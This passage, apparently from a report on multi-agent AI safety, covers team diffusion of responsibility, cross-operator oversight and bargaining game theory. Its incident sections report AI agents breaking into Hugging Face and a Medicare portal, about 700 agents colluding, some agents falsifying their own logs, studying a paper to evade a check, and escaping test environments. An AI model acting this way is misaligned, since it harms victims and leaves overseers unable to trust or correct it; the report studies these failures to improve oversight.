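The agents therefore had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost. Teams usually chose less safety than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models.

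Many natural remedies failed to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't close it, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling each programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

A safety specification, written by the manager and shared with all the programmers, gave a modest and inconsistent improvement. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, was more effective but worked unevenly across models. Only the two together worked reliably. The combination was also the most reliable remedy when teams built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, although it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6.

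Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover harm, or fix the harm they discovered. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The safety specification hardly changed these behaviours, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the job. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in the news task.

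The problem could be worse between separate operators, because a contract divides the work more sharply than a manager does. Suppose a pharmacy's agent and a courier's agent arrange to deliver refrigerated medicine. The pharmacy's agent confirms that the medicine was cold when it left, and the courier's agent confirms that it arrived on time. Both have done their jobs even if the medicine spent the day in a warm van. A standard that required every agent to take responsibility for safety would resemble one of the remedies that failed. A better standard would require the parties to write down what counts as safe and name one agent that must check the final result.

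The safety lead would need narrower powers, though. Few companies would let a rival's agent change their files, but they might let it halt a joint task. Companies might accept an independent lead more readily. When teams wrote consulting proposals, the researchers gave one agent authority over ethics and placed it outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, those teams scored better on ethics than a single agent did.

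The agents in these experiments also had no conflicting interests, and all ran on models from one developer. A courier's agent might avoid finding out that the van was warm if its operator would have to pay for the medicine. The experiments support naming a lead, but they don't show that one company's agents would listen to a lead from another company.

### Measuring whether an agent meets the standard

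A safety standard needs a test, but an agent that passes in one setting may fail in another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A hospital relying on a certificate based on the news task would have been overconfident in the model's safety.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

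Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater ability.

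Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a laboratory could mix random noise into a model's predictions so that the correct word's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5, and the model would look weaker. But if the noise lowered every likely word's probability in the same proportion, the model would still favour the same words and could do the same work.

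Kaplan also warned that the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could build a more capable model while staying within the limit.

A safety score for agents would create similar incentives. If operators needed a low rate of broken contracts on a public test like ContractSim, they could train their agents on that test. The agents might then honor catering contracts like those in the test but break other kinds. Testers could change the tasks often and keep some of them secret, but operators would have to trust a result they couldn't fully check.

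### What a common standard could cost

If agents run by different operators all use the same defence, one flaw can expose them all. Suppose 100 operators each face a 1 per cent chance that a new trick will get past their agents' defences. If they built their defences independently, the trick would get past one of them on average, and almost never ten. If they all use the same defence, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail together and a 99 per cent chance that none do. A standard can reduce the risk of everyone failing together by specifying what agents must do and letting operators choose how. For instance, it might require every agent to ignore hidden instructions, while operators use different software to detect them.

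Updates can also leave agents following different rules. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the labels for a task's status, so software written for older versions can misread them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the JavaScript developer toolkit caught up four months after the specification was final. The toolkits can handle both versions, and a mismatch in message format will often only make an order fail. Agents following different versions of a safety rule could do more harm, like the driving models that pulled over to opposite sides for an ambulance.

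Organizations that write a standard may write it to suit themselves. The announcement of NIST's initiative lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of its aims, so operators in other countries have reason to examine its proposals closely. Companies face similar temptations. A large marketplace might propose, in the name of fair bargaining, that agents should not mention a competitor's prices.

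Compliance costs can shut out smaller rivals even if the rules are neutral. A €50,000 certification costs 5 cents per deal for an operator whose agents make a million deals, but €50 per deal for one whose agents make a thousand. One solution is to match the requirements to the possible harm. An agent that orders menus may need little more than a verified operator and a spending limit, while one that handles medicine or passports might have to meet the full standard.

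## Who can oversee agents that belong to different operators?

A safety standard is not very useful if nobody can check whether agents follow it. An operator can read its own agent's instructions, messages and actions, but usually sees only what the other operator's agent sends. As a result, an exchange between two agents can cause harm that neither operator notices.

In the medicine delivery, for example, the pharmacy's agent might wrongly assume the van is refrigerated and let the parcel wait until evening. Both companies' logs would look sensible, and only somebody who knew about both the medicine and the van would notice the problem.

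People can exploit this gap. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. This got past Anthropic's monitoring, even though all the agents ran on Anthropic's models. If the group had spread the tasks over several companies' models, no single company would have seen all of them.

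The victim may not even know whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the owner of a website under attack has a record of an agent's requests but no direct way to connect them to an operator. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had analysed the attack largely with its own AI but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

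### Tracing agents and undoing harm

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed shared systems outside the agents, just as roads have traffic lights even when people drive well. These systems would attribute actions to operators, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm.

A service would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company by verifying their identity and then linking it to a particular running copy of the agent. The identity could stay private, for example if a trusted intermediary held it and released it only for legal action. The agent could also carry an ID that lists its certificates, such as one showing which tools it can use. Other agents could then refuse to deal with an agent that lacked certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about insecure sites.

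To shape how agents interact, Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for a person to step in, shared message protocols and mechanisms that enforce commitments. To deal with harm, they propose systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

Companies already use message protocols such as A2A, but the Airlock, which would enforce commitments, and NIST's project on agent identity are still only plans. Some actions can be rolled back, as when a bank reverses a payment, but others can't, such as showing a file to a stranger.

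The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) argues that regulators cannot build all this alone, because much of it has to run on private companies' systems. But operators can adopt some of these measures without waiting for everyone else. Chan and colleagues note that human oversight and rollbacks help even if few operators adopt them, whereas IDs work only if other parties recognise them.

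IDs don't help when an agent breaks in with a stolen password, because the agent won't show its ID. The victim then depends on the responsible operator to search its own records and come forward.

### A duty to notify

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

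- **19 June:** The agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, got into the portal and retrieved some data that was not public.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours.
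- **19 September:** The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach, nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

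If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within three days of recording a breach, Services Australia would have received the email about 26 days earlier. Operators would also have to review their agents' actions sooner, because this requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Services Australia checked its tip-off inbox once a day, so each operator would need to publish a contact that somebody monitors at all hours.

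The Hugging Face case also calls for a duty in the other direction. A victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it could send technical traces of the attack to other operators, who would have to search their logs and answer by a deadline.

An operator has a financial reason to hide a breach, because reporting it gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit. Suppose a breach causes €100,000 of damage and the victim has a 30 per cent chance of tracing it without help. An operator that reports the breach pays €100,000, while one that hides it pays an average of €30,000 (0.3 × €100,000). Reporting is cheaper only if an operator caught hiding a breach has to pay more than about €333,000 (€100,000 / 0.3). If the agreement halved the damages for prompt reporting, that threshold would fall to about €167,000, but the victim would have to bear half the loss or insure against it.

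### Who checks the operator's account?

A notice is still the operator's own version of what happened. The table compares four ways for operators to let someone else check it.

| Who oversees the agents | What operators reveal | Whom they must trust | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operators inspect each other | Their agents, and perhaps their records, to a rival | The rival | The rival copies secrets, or both sides agree to go easy |
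| A neutral third party | Selected records, and access to staff | The outside experts | The operator controls the evidence or the questions |
| A public authority | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement requires | A government | The authority makes mistakes or has no power over a foreign operator |
| An AI monitor working for several operators | A constant stream of messages and actions | Whoever builds and runs the monitor | The monitor misses harm or colludes with the agents it watches |

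### Rivals testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the kind of public API any paying developer could use. The companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results.

In the exchange, each company found problems in the other's models. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. Anthropic found that OpenAI's two reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed concerning behaviour, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

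OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the models. In one set of tests, for example, human testers had found the prompts by probing OpenAI's own models. A Claude model could do well on those prompts and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

The arrangement was easy to accept because both companies tested models that were already public, and neither had to hand over records of what its agents had done for customers. The pharmacy and the courier could test each other's agents in the same way, with staged deliveries, before trusting them with real medicine. Those tests might reveal an agent that never asks about refrigeration, but they wouldn't show what happened during a particular real delivery.

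### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack went much further. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how they investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

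The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry covered. The inquiry did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the security damage or OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could publish the general terms of the inquiry and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important from their report. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

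The researchers could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which later added about 200 more. Each transcript is a record of an agent's actions and written reasoning. The full set of messages between the agents arrived late on the last day, and the researchers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

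OpenAI invited them back twice. On the second visit, they tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had written them, and the results suggested that their transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI ran its own check and estimated that they had about 30 per cent of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts. A new sample of 100 messages showed that these covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity.

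The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and would probably have missed it if they had visited only once.

The sampling method would suit agents of different operators particularly well, because each operator has its own list of the messages their agents exchanged. An inspector could pick 100 messages at random from the pharmacy's list and look for them in the courier's records. If the courier had withheld 3 per cent of the messages on the pharmacy's list, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one missing message.

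The inquiry also depended heavily on AI. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read them. These agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied, but could not rule it out.

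The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator that needs an invitation will always face this problem. A contract could reduce it by giving the other party the right to start an inquiry after a serious incident and by setting the terms of access in advance.

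METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to have the access they need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

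Outsiders could also start work before anything goes wrong. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses agents internally. The research organisation Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Coverage mattered in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for the tests that led to the attack, and OpenAI reported that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe.

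### A public authority

A public authority could demand records from both operators by law, even if one would never agree to an inspection voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) currently works more cooperatively. It tests leading models before and after deployment and works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

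A public body that oversees other operators' agents also needs someone to oversee its own, because it can lose control of them too. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work by October.

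Oversight is harder when the operators are in different countries. In the Medicare case, the agent belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and the portal to an Australian agency. An Australian inspector would probably have needed OpenAI's consent, or help from the US government, to see the agent's records. Operators could agree in their contract to give each other's regulators access, though a government might forbid its companies to do so.

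### AI monitors and what they can still see

People cannot read millions of exchanges between agents, so developers commonly have one AI agent watch another. As AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, the monitor reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down while planning. A monitor that worked for both the pharmacy and the courier could compare the medicine's storage instructions with the van's equipment and raise an alarm before the van left.

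Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from another model family, because whatever misleads an agent may also mislead a monitor running on the same model. This may be hard for operators that use different models but share one monitor. If the pharmacy's agent runs on Claude and the courier's on GPT, the monitor would need to come from a third developer.

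*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and some kinds of training give models more control over what their written reasoning shows.

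An agreement that relies on sharing agents' written reasoning may therefore offer less protection with each new model. Operators would do better to base shared oversight on what agents do and on limits that hold whatever an agent is thinking. For example, the courier's system could refuse to dispatch a van unless its thermometer shows a safe temperature. Operators would also accept this kind of oversight more easily, since an agent's reasoning can reveal its bargaining position. But an agent's actions often look harmless until the damage is done, so a monitor without useful reasoning to read will catch some problems too late.

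Even a good monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose two operators' agents exchange a million messages a day, ten of which are harmful. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless messages, it raises about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are real. A person who investigates every alarm will read about a thousand harmless messages a day, some of them about customers' health or money.

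### Trade secrets and privacy

Oversight exposes information that an operator or its customers would rather keep private. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers' private report contained over 100 excerpts of agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30, to protect its intellectual property, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers therefore had to trust the researchers' statement that, except where noted, nothing important was missing.

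Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so a private inspector's approval means less than it would in a mature field. Other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it.

Publishing everything is risky because agents can read it and use it to evade oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had studied a published paper about their test and tried to get around a check they thought the paper described. Overseers could publish their findings and general methods but keep the exact triggers for an alarm secret. However, outsiders could not fully judge how well the alarm works without knowing those triggers.

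In business deals, an overseer should see only what it needs, because reading both sides' instructions during a negotiation would reveal both price limits. It could read the instructions after the deal closes, but an old price limit may still be useful to a rival in the next negotiation.

Operators could also keep their records to themselves until a dispute arises. For each message, both sides would compute a short code called a hash and send only the hash to a third party. If anyone later changed even one letter of the message, its hash would no longer match. The hash doesn't reveal the message, as long as the operators add random characters to messages short enough to guess. If medicine arrived warm, the pharmacy and courier would show the third party only the records of that delivery, and the third party would check them against the stored hashes.

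A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the operator filed it, but the record may have been false from the start. If an agent falsifies its log as it works, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the false entry will still have a valid hash. The third party therefore also needs evidence the agent can't edit, such as readings sent directly from the van's thermometer or the other company's copy of the messages.

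## Can an agreement between AI systems make conflict worse?

To make an agreement hold, each side must commit to something it may later prefer not to do. The ability to commit also makes threats work, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* applies this point to AI systems. Software that pays a supplier automatically could also attack a rival automatically.

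### A threat that carries itself out

Suppose firms A and B share a computer and each gets 50 of its 100 points of computing time. A wants 70, and threatens to jam the computer unless B settles for 30. If A jammed it, B would lose 30 points and A would lose 10.

If B refuses, A gets 50 by backing down and 40 by jamming, so it backs down. B can foresee this, so it ignores the threat.

Now suppose A installs a program that will jam the computer at midnight unless B accepts, and A cannot switch it off. B gets 30 points by accepting and 50 − 30 = 20 by refusing, so it accepts. A gets its 70 points without jamming the computer.

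But B can install the same kind of program. If both firms do so before either sees what the other has done, their demands add up to 140. Both programs run, and each firm gets 50 − 10 − 30 = 10.

| | B installs nothing | B installs the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A installs nothing | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A installs the program | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

Games with this structure are called Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both drivers do it, they crash.

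If neither firm can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each installs the program half the time and averages 40 points. Each would get 50 if neither could bind itself. The ability to do so therefore leaves both firms worse off, though either would benefit from being the only one to have it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives one reason to think that better commitments will help promises more than threats. The other side usually has to make an effort to verify a complicated commitment. A trading partner has good reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may refuse. Crude commitment devices, such as a program that jams a computer at midnight, are an exception because anyone can understand them. They suit threats but are too simple for most trade contracts.

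### Racing to commit

The firm that installs its program first gets 70 points, as long as the other firm finds out in time. Both firms therefore have a reason to hurry, which leads to a commitment race.

The danger, as Clifton described, is that the two sides make incompatible demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni attributes this to the delay before each side can verify what the other has committed to.

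Hurrying makes a clash more likely. Suppose verification takes six minutes. If each side commits at a random moment within the same hour, there is a 19 per cent chance that they commit less than six minutes apart and clash. If both rush to commit within the first ten minutes, the chance is 84 per cent.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes such contests more generally. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each need to settle on a program that will bargain for them. Until both know which program the other has chosen, each can do one of three things at any moment:

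- bind itself, either to a complete program or to a partial constraint such as never accepting less than half;
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

Once Alice and Bob know each other's programs, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob split the resource. Otherwise, each program follows its stated policy, which may mean a fight.

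This model lets agents commit at different times and in stages, unlike Tennenholtz's program games. It also doesn't assume that they reach an equilibrium, where each would be right about how the other tends to behave. Leaving out that assumption seems sensible for systems from rival developers that have never interacted.

Less realistically, the model also assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that nobody has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, so nobody has a reputation to protect. It leaves out the strategic choices of human developers. DiGiovanni does not expect imperfect credibility or private information to change which remedies look most promising, but they do affect how urgent the problem is. Today, an operator can usually switch off its own agent, which makes the agent's threats and promises less credible.

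### Waiting, or committing on conditions

Agents that understand the danger could avoid it by making their commitments conditional. For example, A could adopt the rule "accept an equal split, but jam the computer if B has bound itself to demand more". If B sees this rule before committing itself, it gets 50 by accepting an equal split and 10 by binding itself to demand 70, so it accepts. If both firms adopt the rule, neither jams the computer.

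The rule fails if B has already bound itself. A must then either jam the computer, which leaves both with 10, or give way and get 30. If B knows that A will give way, B has a reason to make the demand. Waiting has the same weakness, because a rival may make its demand while the agent is still thinking.

DiGiovanni suggests that an agent, A, could close its information channel until it is ready to commit. Another agent, B, gains from making an early demand only if A learns of it and gives way, so B has less reason to make one if it can see that A's channel is closed. But B may close its own channel for the same reason, and the two could then commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

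Careful agents with enough time could therefore probably avoid most clashes with each other. But a careful agent has much less protection against a hasty one, which a developer in a hurry could build by giving an agent a fixed demand.

### Making a carried-out threat harmless

Another approach is to make clashes between demands less destructive when they occur. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the theory in 2022. It grew out of the idea of surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed that idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

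Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that decides how to respond to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

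Firms A and B could do something similar. Each tells its agent to count 10 points of computing time wasted by the other firm as a 30-point loss. Their programs can then threaten to waste 10 points of their own firm's computing time instead of jamming the computer. If the demands clash, each firm gets 50 − 10 = 40 points instead of 10. The agents subtract another 30 and still value a clash at 10, so they should make demands as often as before. If each still installs its program half the time, the firms average 47.5 points instead of 40.

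The gain disappears if the firms set the demands themselves, knowing that a clash now does less harm. Each firm then does better by demanding 70, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 50 against a firm with no program, and 40 instead of 30 against a firm with one. Both therefore always demand 70 and get 40 each, the same average as without surrogate goals.

### Agreeing without agreeing on who would win

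The firms may not be able to simply agree on 50 points each. If A is confident that B will give way, it expects 70 and won't accept 50, and B may be equally confident. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how two players can make an agreement without settling who would have won.

Their example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option, to concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces 8 points in total, and no other outcome produces more than 6, so both can gain if player 1 gives some of the points to player 2.

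Under the agreement, each player privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what the players must do. If player 1 wrote "dare" and player 2 wrote "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives back 3 points. If both wrote "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

| What the players choose | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
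| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 (on average) |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every number in the last column is half the original number plus 2.5. This doesn't change the relative strength of the players' reasons to dare or swerve, so they should choose as they would have without the agreement. No result is worse for either player, so both can sign even if each expects to win. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made these improvements considerably more common and larger.

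The method assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Language models may not do this. In Sajja and colleagues' catering game, two of the three models broke contracts more often when the game was changed to a larger deal over computing power.

### Can language models keep a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They sampled each model's decision 20 times per threat and compared how often it gave in to each kind.

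Explaining surrogate goals in the model's instructions worked poorly. Further training on example responses worked much better, and so did a three-step method. First, the model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat in a new session. In a third session, the model sees only the rewritten threat and decides whether to give in, so it can't reason that burning money would do its user no harm. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

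In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, and the researchers had to tell them not to give in. These were old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may respond more sensibly.

### Why one side might refuse

Alice would switch to threatening to burn money only if she believed that Bob's agent cared about it as much as about the advertisements. Even then, both threats would work equally well, so she would have no reason to prefer burning money. Bob could give her a reason by having his agent give in slightly less often to threats of advertisements. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, this could lead to more of the advertisements Bob wanted to avoid.

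Each side may fear that the other will demand more if a clash would do less damage. DiGiovanni suggests taking part only if the other side demands no more and no less than it would have if you had refused. But it is hard to verify what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The two sides may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which one to use.

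*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a way to handle clashes through renegotiation. Each side's program makes its usual demands, but if the result would be wasteful, the programs replace it with one that is better for both. For example, two AI systems could agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni reports that, under certain conditions, each side prefers to join a scheme that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. For A and B, that would mean at least 30 points each after a clash, instead of 10. The proof assumes that both sides commit independently and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Nobody can yet verify this for a large neural network.

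An agent may also set its demands high if it fixes them before it adopts a surrogate goal, because it no longer has much to lose from a clash. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval even when no human can be reached. But that prohibition protects against much more than failed bargaining, so it seems safer for operators to choose any surrogate goal themselves before the agent starts to bargain.

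### Alliances that alarm outsiders

An agreement can keep the peace between its members and still provoke a conflict with an outsider. Suppose firms A and C are competing for computing time worth 100 points. Each would win a fight half the time and lose 15 points by fighting, whatever the outcome, so C can expect a net gain of 35 points. A then signs a defence pact with firm B, under which their agents will treat an attack on one as an attack on both. C's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, which reduces its expected gain to 5 points.

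A may want the pact only for protection, but it can now demand almost the whole prize. C therefore has a reason to attack before the pact takes effect, or to form its own pact with a fourth firm, D. The second pact might restore the balance, but a quarrel between any two firms in opposite blocs would then involve all four.

Chupilkin tested the effect of adding a third agent but did not test alliances. An attack ended 81.3 per cent of games with three agents and 65 per cent of games with two, and the models wrote more about striking first when there were three. Most of the increase may come from having one more potential attacker. If each agent attacked independently at the rate implied by the two-agent games, adding a third would raise the share of games ending in an attack to about 79 per cent.

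A and B could make their pact less alarming by letting C join on the same terms, or by letting C verify that their agents will act together only in defence. If the pact's main purpose is to win a larger share from C, they are unlikely to offer either.

### Terms that outlast the balance of power

An agreement can also fail because its terms stay fixed while the parties' strength changes. Suppose B would win a fight against A with probability 0.3. B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 points from fighting, so it accepts a permanent share of 20.

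Two years later, B has a better model and would win a fight with probability 0.6. It can now expect 45 from fighting, which is more than it gets under the agreement that earlier prevented a conflict, so it has a reason to start one. B prefers fighting to keeping the terms whenever its probability of winning is above 0.35. A may foresee this and attack while A is still stronger.

Stricter enforcement could stop B from ignoring the agreement, but B would then have a reason to attack whatever enforces it, such as the escrow service or the shared monitor. The agreement could instead adjust the shares as each side's strength changes. That removes the reason to revolt, but gives both sides a reason to build strength and to dispute how it is measured. Regular reviews of the terms could at least let B ask for more before it has to choose between fighting and accepting 20 points indefinitely.

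### Retaliation after a false alarm

Automatic punishment can deter cheating, but it is dangerous if the detection system makes mistakes. Suppose A and B agree that either may cut the other off from a shared computer if it detects an attack. If their agents check every minute and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, each agent will wrongly detect an attack about once a week.

When A's agent does so, it cuts B off. B's agent correctly identifies this as an attack and retaliates, which gives A's agent real evidence that B is hostile. If each response takes two seconds and a person needs ten minutes to step in, the agents can exchange 300 responses before anyone intervenes.

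Similar failures have happened with simpler systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that nuclear deterrence has nearly led to mistaken launches because of details such as unusual weather. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. They warn that two states' cybersecurity agents could escalate in a similar way if the attacking agent learns that bolder attacks work better and the defending agent learns to strike back.

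A second detector could make false alarms much rarer. If each detector gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks and their errors were independent, both would give one at the same time about once in 190 years. In practice, the same software fault or power cut could cause false alarms in both.

Requiring a person to approve every response would prevent a spiral but give a real attacker time to do damage. The agreement could instead let agents block suspicious traffic at once but require approval before they damage the other side's systems. An agent could then refuse a single suspicious command on its own, but would need approval to cut B off from the whole computer.

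### AI systems in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI systems use threats in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

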